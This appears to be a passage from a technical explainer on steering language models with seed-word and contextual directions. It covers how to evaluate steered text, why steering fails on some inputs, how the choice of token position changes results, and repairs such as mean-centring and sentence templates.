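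To test whether they could change a story's genre, Jorgensen and colleagues counted word stems that appeared in only one genre's stories. Steering towards a genre made its words more frequent. Such a count picks up words such as "magical" and "fairy" but not changes in plot. In one published example, a story about a boy who wants to play professional football became one about a boy who finds a fairy in the garden.

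Human readers and model judges can recognise the wrong sense of a word, a negation or a sarcastic tone, and they can give credit for safety described in other words. A model judge's accuracy depends on the task. Gao and colleagues had three models judge open-ended answers, and the combined scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180. But the judge that Luo and colleagues used to classify factual corrections had an average F1 score, which reflects both how many cases a classifier finds and how many of its findings are correct, of 0.56. They had required 0.80 in advance. Human raters agreed almost perfectly on the same answers, so ambiguous text doesn't explain the judge's errors. Language models often mishandle "not", so a judge could make the same mistake as the model it is scoring. It would be sensible to check the judge on the negated and sarcastic sentences from the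 matched set.

Judges who see only the steered text can't tell whether the model would have written the same thing without steering. People who know which text is steered may look for the intended effect, so they should see both versions unlabelled and in random order. People may also overlook stray spaces or a gradual loss of variety, which a program can detect.

A direction's effect on multiple-choice answers can differ from its effect on open-ended ones, so testing it requires reading the text the model generates. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 models. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusal in open-ended ones. The sycophancy direction increased sycophancy only in open-ended answers.

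### When the seeds are not to blame

Even good contextual directions fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets and found several in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Some behaviours seemed impossible to steer. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or Yes or No, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when building the directions. These reversals can't be seen in an average over prompts, so test results should also include the number of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect.

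Some of the apparent failures may come from technical choices. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and types of expert. They computed each direction by comparing prompts that asked the model to take on the concept with prompts that did not. All the prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the researchers varied which of these they took the hidden states from.

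| Source of the hidden states | Fears | Moods | Average of five kinds of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the assistant's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Best token chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Earlier work had used the closing marker, and with it most fears looked impossible to steer. Moving two tokens back made most of them steerable, with the same prompts and learning method. For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that attended most to the instruction naming the concept. When they also weighted each prompt by that attention, the average rose to 94.8%.

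In a sample of 25 concepts, steering worked much better at the layers where attention to the instruction was most often significant than at those where it was least often significant. Steering all the layers worked best in the 8B model, while in a 70B model steering about half of them worked nearly as well.

Each percentage is an average over five questions per concept. The percentages are somewhat generous because Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the best result from several steering strengths for each question. If a judge wrongly accepted 10% of answers, it would wrongly accept at least one of six independent attempts 47% of the time. That could inflate every row of the table, but it doesn't explain the large differences between rows.

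A seed-word direction comes from the table, so it has no source position to choose, but the person steering still chooses the table, the layers, the strength and the positions that receive the vector. A bad choice of any of these could make a good list look useless. Testing other settings first avoids rewriting a list that works, though better settings won't fix every direction, as Wang and colleagues found with their baseline. If the direction still fails, the pattern of results suggests where to look for the problem.

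| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The contextual direction also fails | Settings, or a behaviour that is hard to steer | Other layers, positions and strengths |
| Unrelated words steer equally well | The direction contains little of the concept | Hidden states instead of table rows |
| One seed alone brings in another topic | A second sense | Replace that seed |
| Word fragments or non-words appear | Split seeds | Use whole words or hidden states |
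| Steering fails mainly after quotation marks or line breaks | Written form | Add the missing forms |
| Steering works except after "not" | Negation in the text | Other seeds are unlikely to help |

### What the repairs fix and cost

The simplest repair is to replace ambiguous seeds with words that have one sense. In the earlier calculation, a single seed with a cosine of 0.8 to the concept does as well as the average of three ambiguous ones. However, words with one sense are often rarer, and tokenizers are more likely to split them. A dictionary can also miss a second sense, as WordNet's figures did with "bank", so listing the nearest neighbours of each seed's row is a useful second check.

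Subtracting a background mean removes what all vectors share. Jorgensen and colleagues describe each hidden state as

x = αf + b + noise

where f is the wanted behaviour, α is how strongly the text shows it and b is an offset common to all the model's states. Averaging many examples removes most of the noise but keeps b. Subtracting the average over ordinary text then removes b as well. After this step, which they call mean-centring, the tokens nearest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". In GPT-J-6B, they also tested vectors meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, mean-centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on two of them. It didn't help at every layer.

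The same step takes little computation for a seed list, because the background is the average row of the table. But the benefit may be small. If a shared offset accounts for all of the 0.016 average cosine between random rows in Llama 3.1 8B, the offset has a cosine of about 0.13 with a single row. If 20 seeds each have a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, the offset's cosine with their average is still only 0.20. Subtracting an opposing list already removes the offset, so centring matters mainly when the seeds are averaged without one. Later contextual methods often include a similar subtraction, including one of those that Davarmanesh and colleagues tested.

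Centring can't remove a second sense that the seeds share, because that sense isn't common to the whole vocabulary. It doesn't restore the order of a split word's pieces either. Subtracting words in the same written form also corrects for differences in spacing and capitals, but it needs a carefully matched list.

The most thorough repair is to run each seed through the model inside sentences and average its hidden states at the chosen layer. By that layer, the model has usually combined the pieces of split words and used the context to narrow down the sense. The vector also comes from the layer where it will be added. None of the studies described here compares this method with averaging table rows. Contextual directions have worked in other cases, which suggests that this method should work better, but spelling would still have some influence.

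This repair requires example text, which seed words were supposed to make unnecessary. The clues to the right sense have to come before the seed, as in "She paid in the cheque at the bank". In "The bank accepted her cheque", the model reaches "bank" before it has any clue. The results from Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest recording states at several positions, such as the seed's last token and the end of the sentence, and testing each.

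Reusing a few templates avoids writing separate sentences for each seed. For the concept of safety, one template could be "The engineer checked the bridge and found it", followed by each seed in turn. The resulting states will also contain information about engineers and bridges. Putting neutral adjectives such as "long" or "wooden" in the same template and subtracting their average state should remove most of that information.
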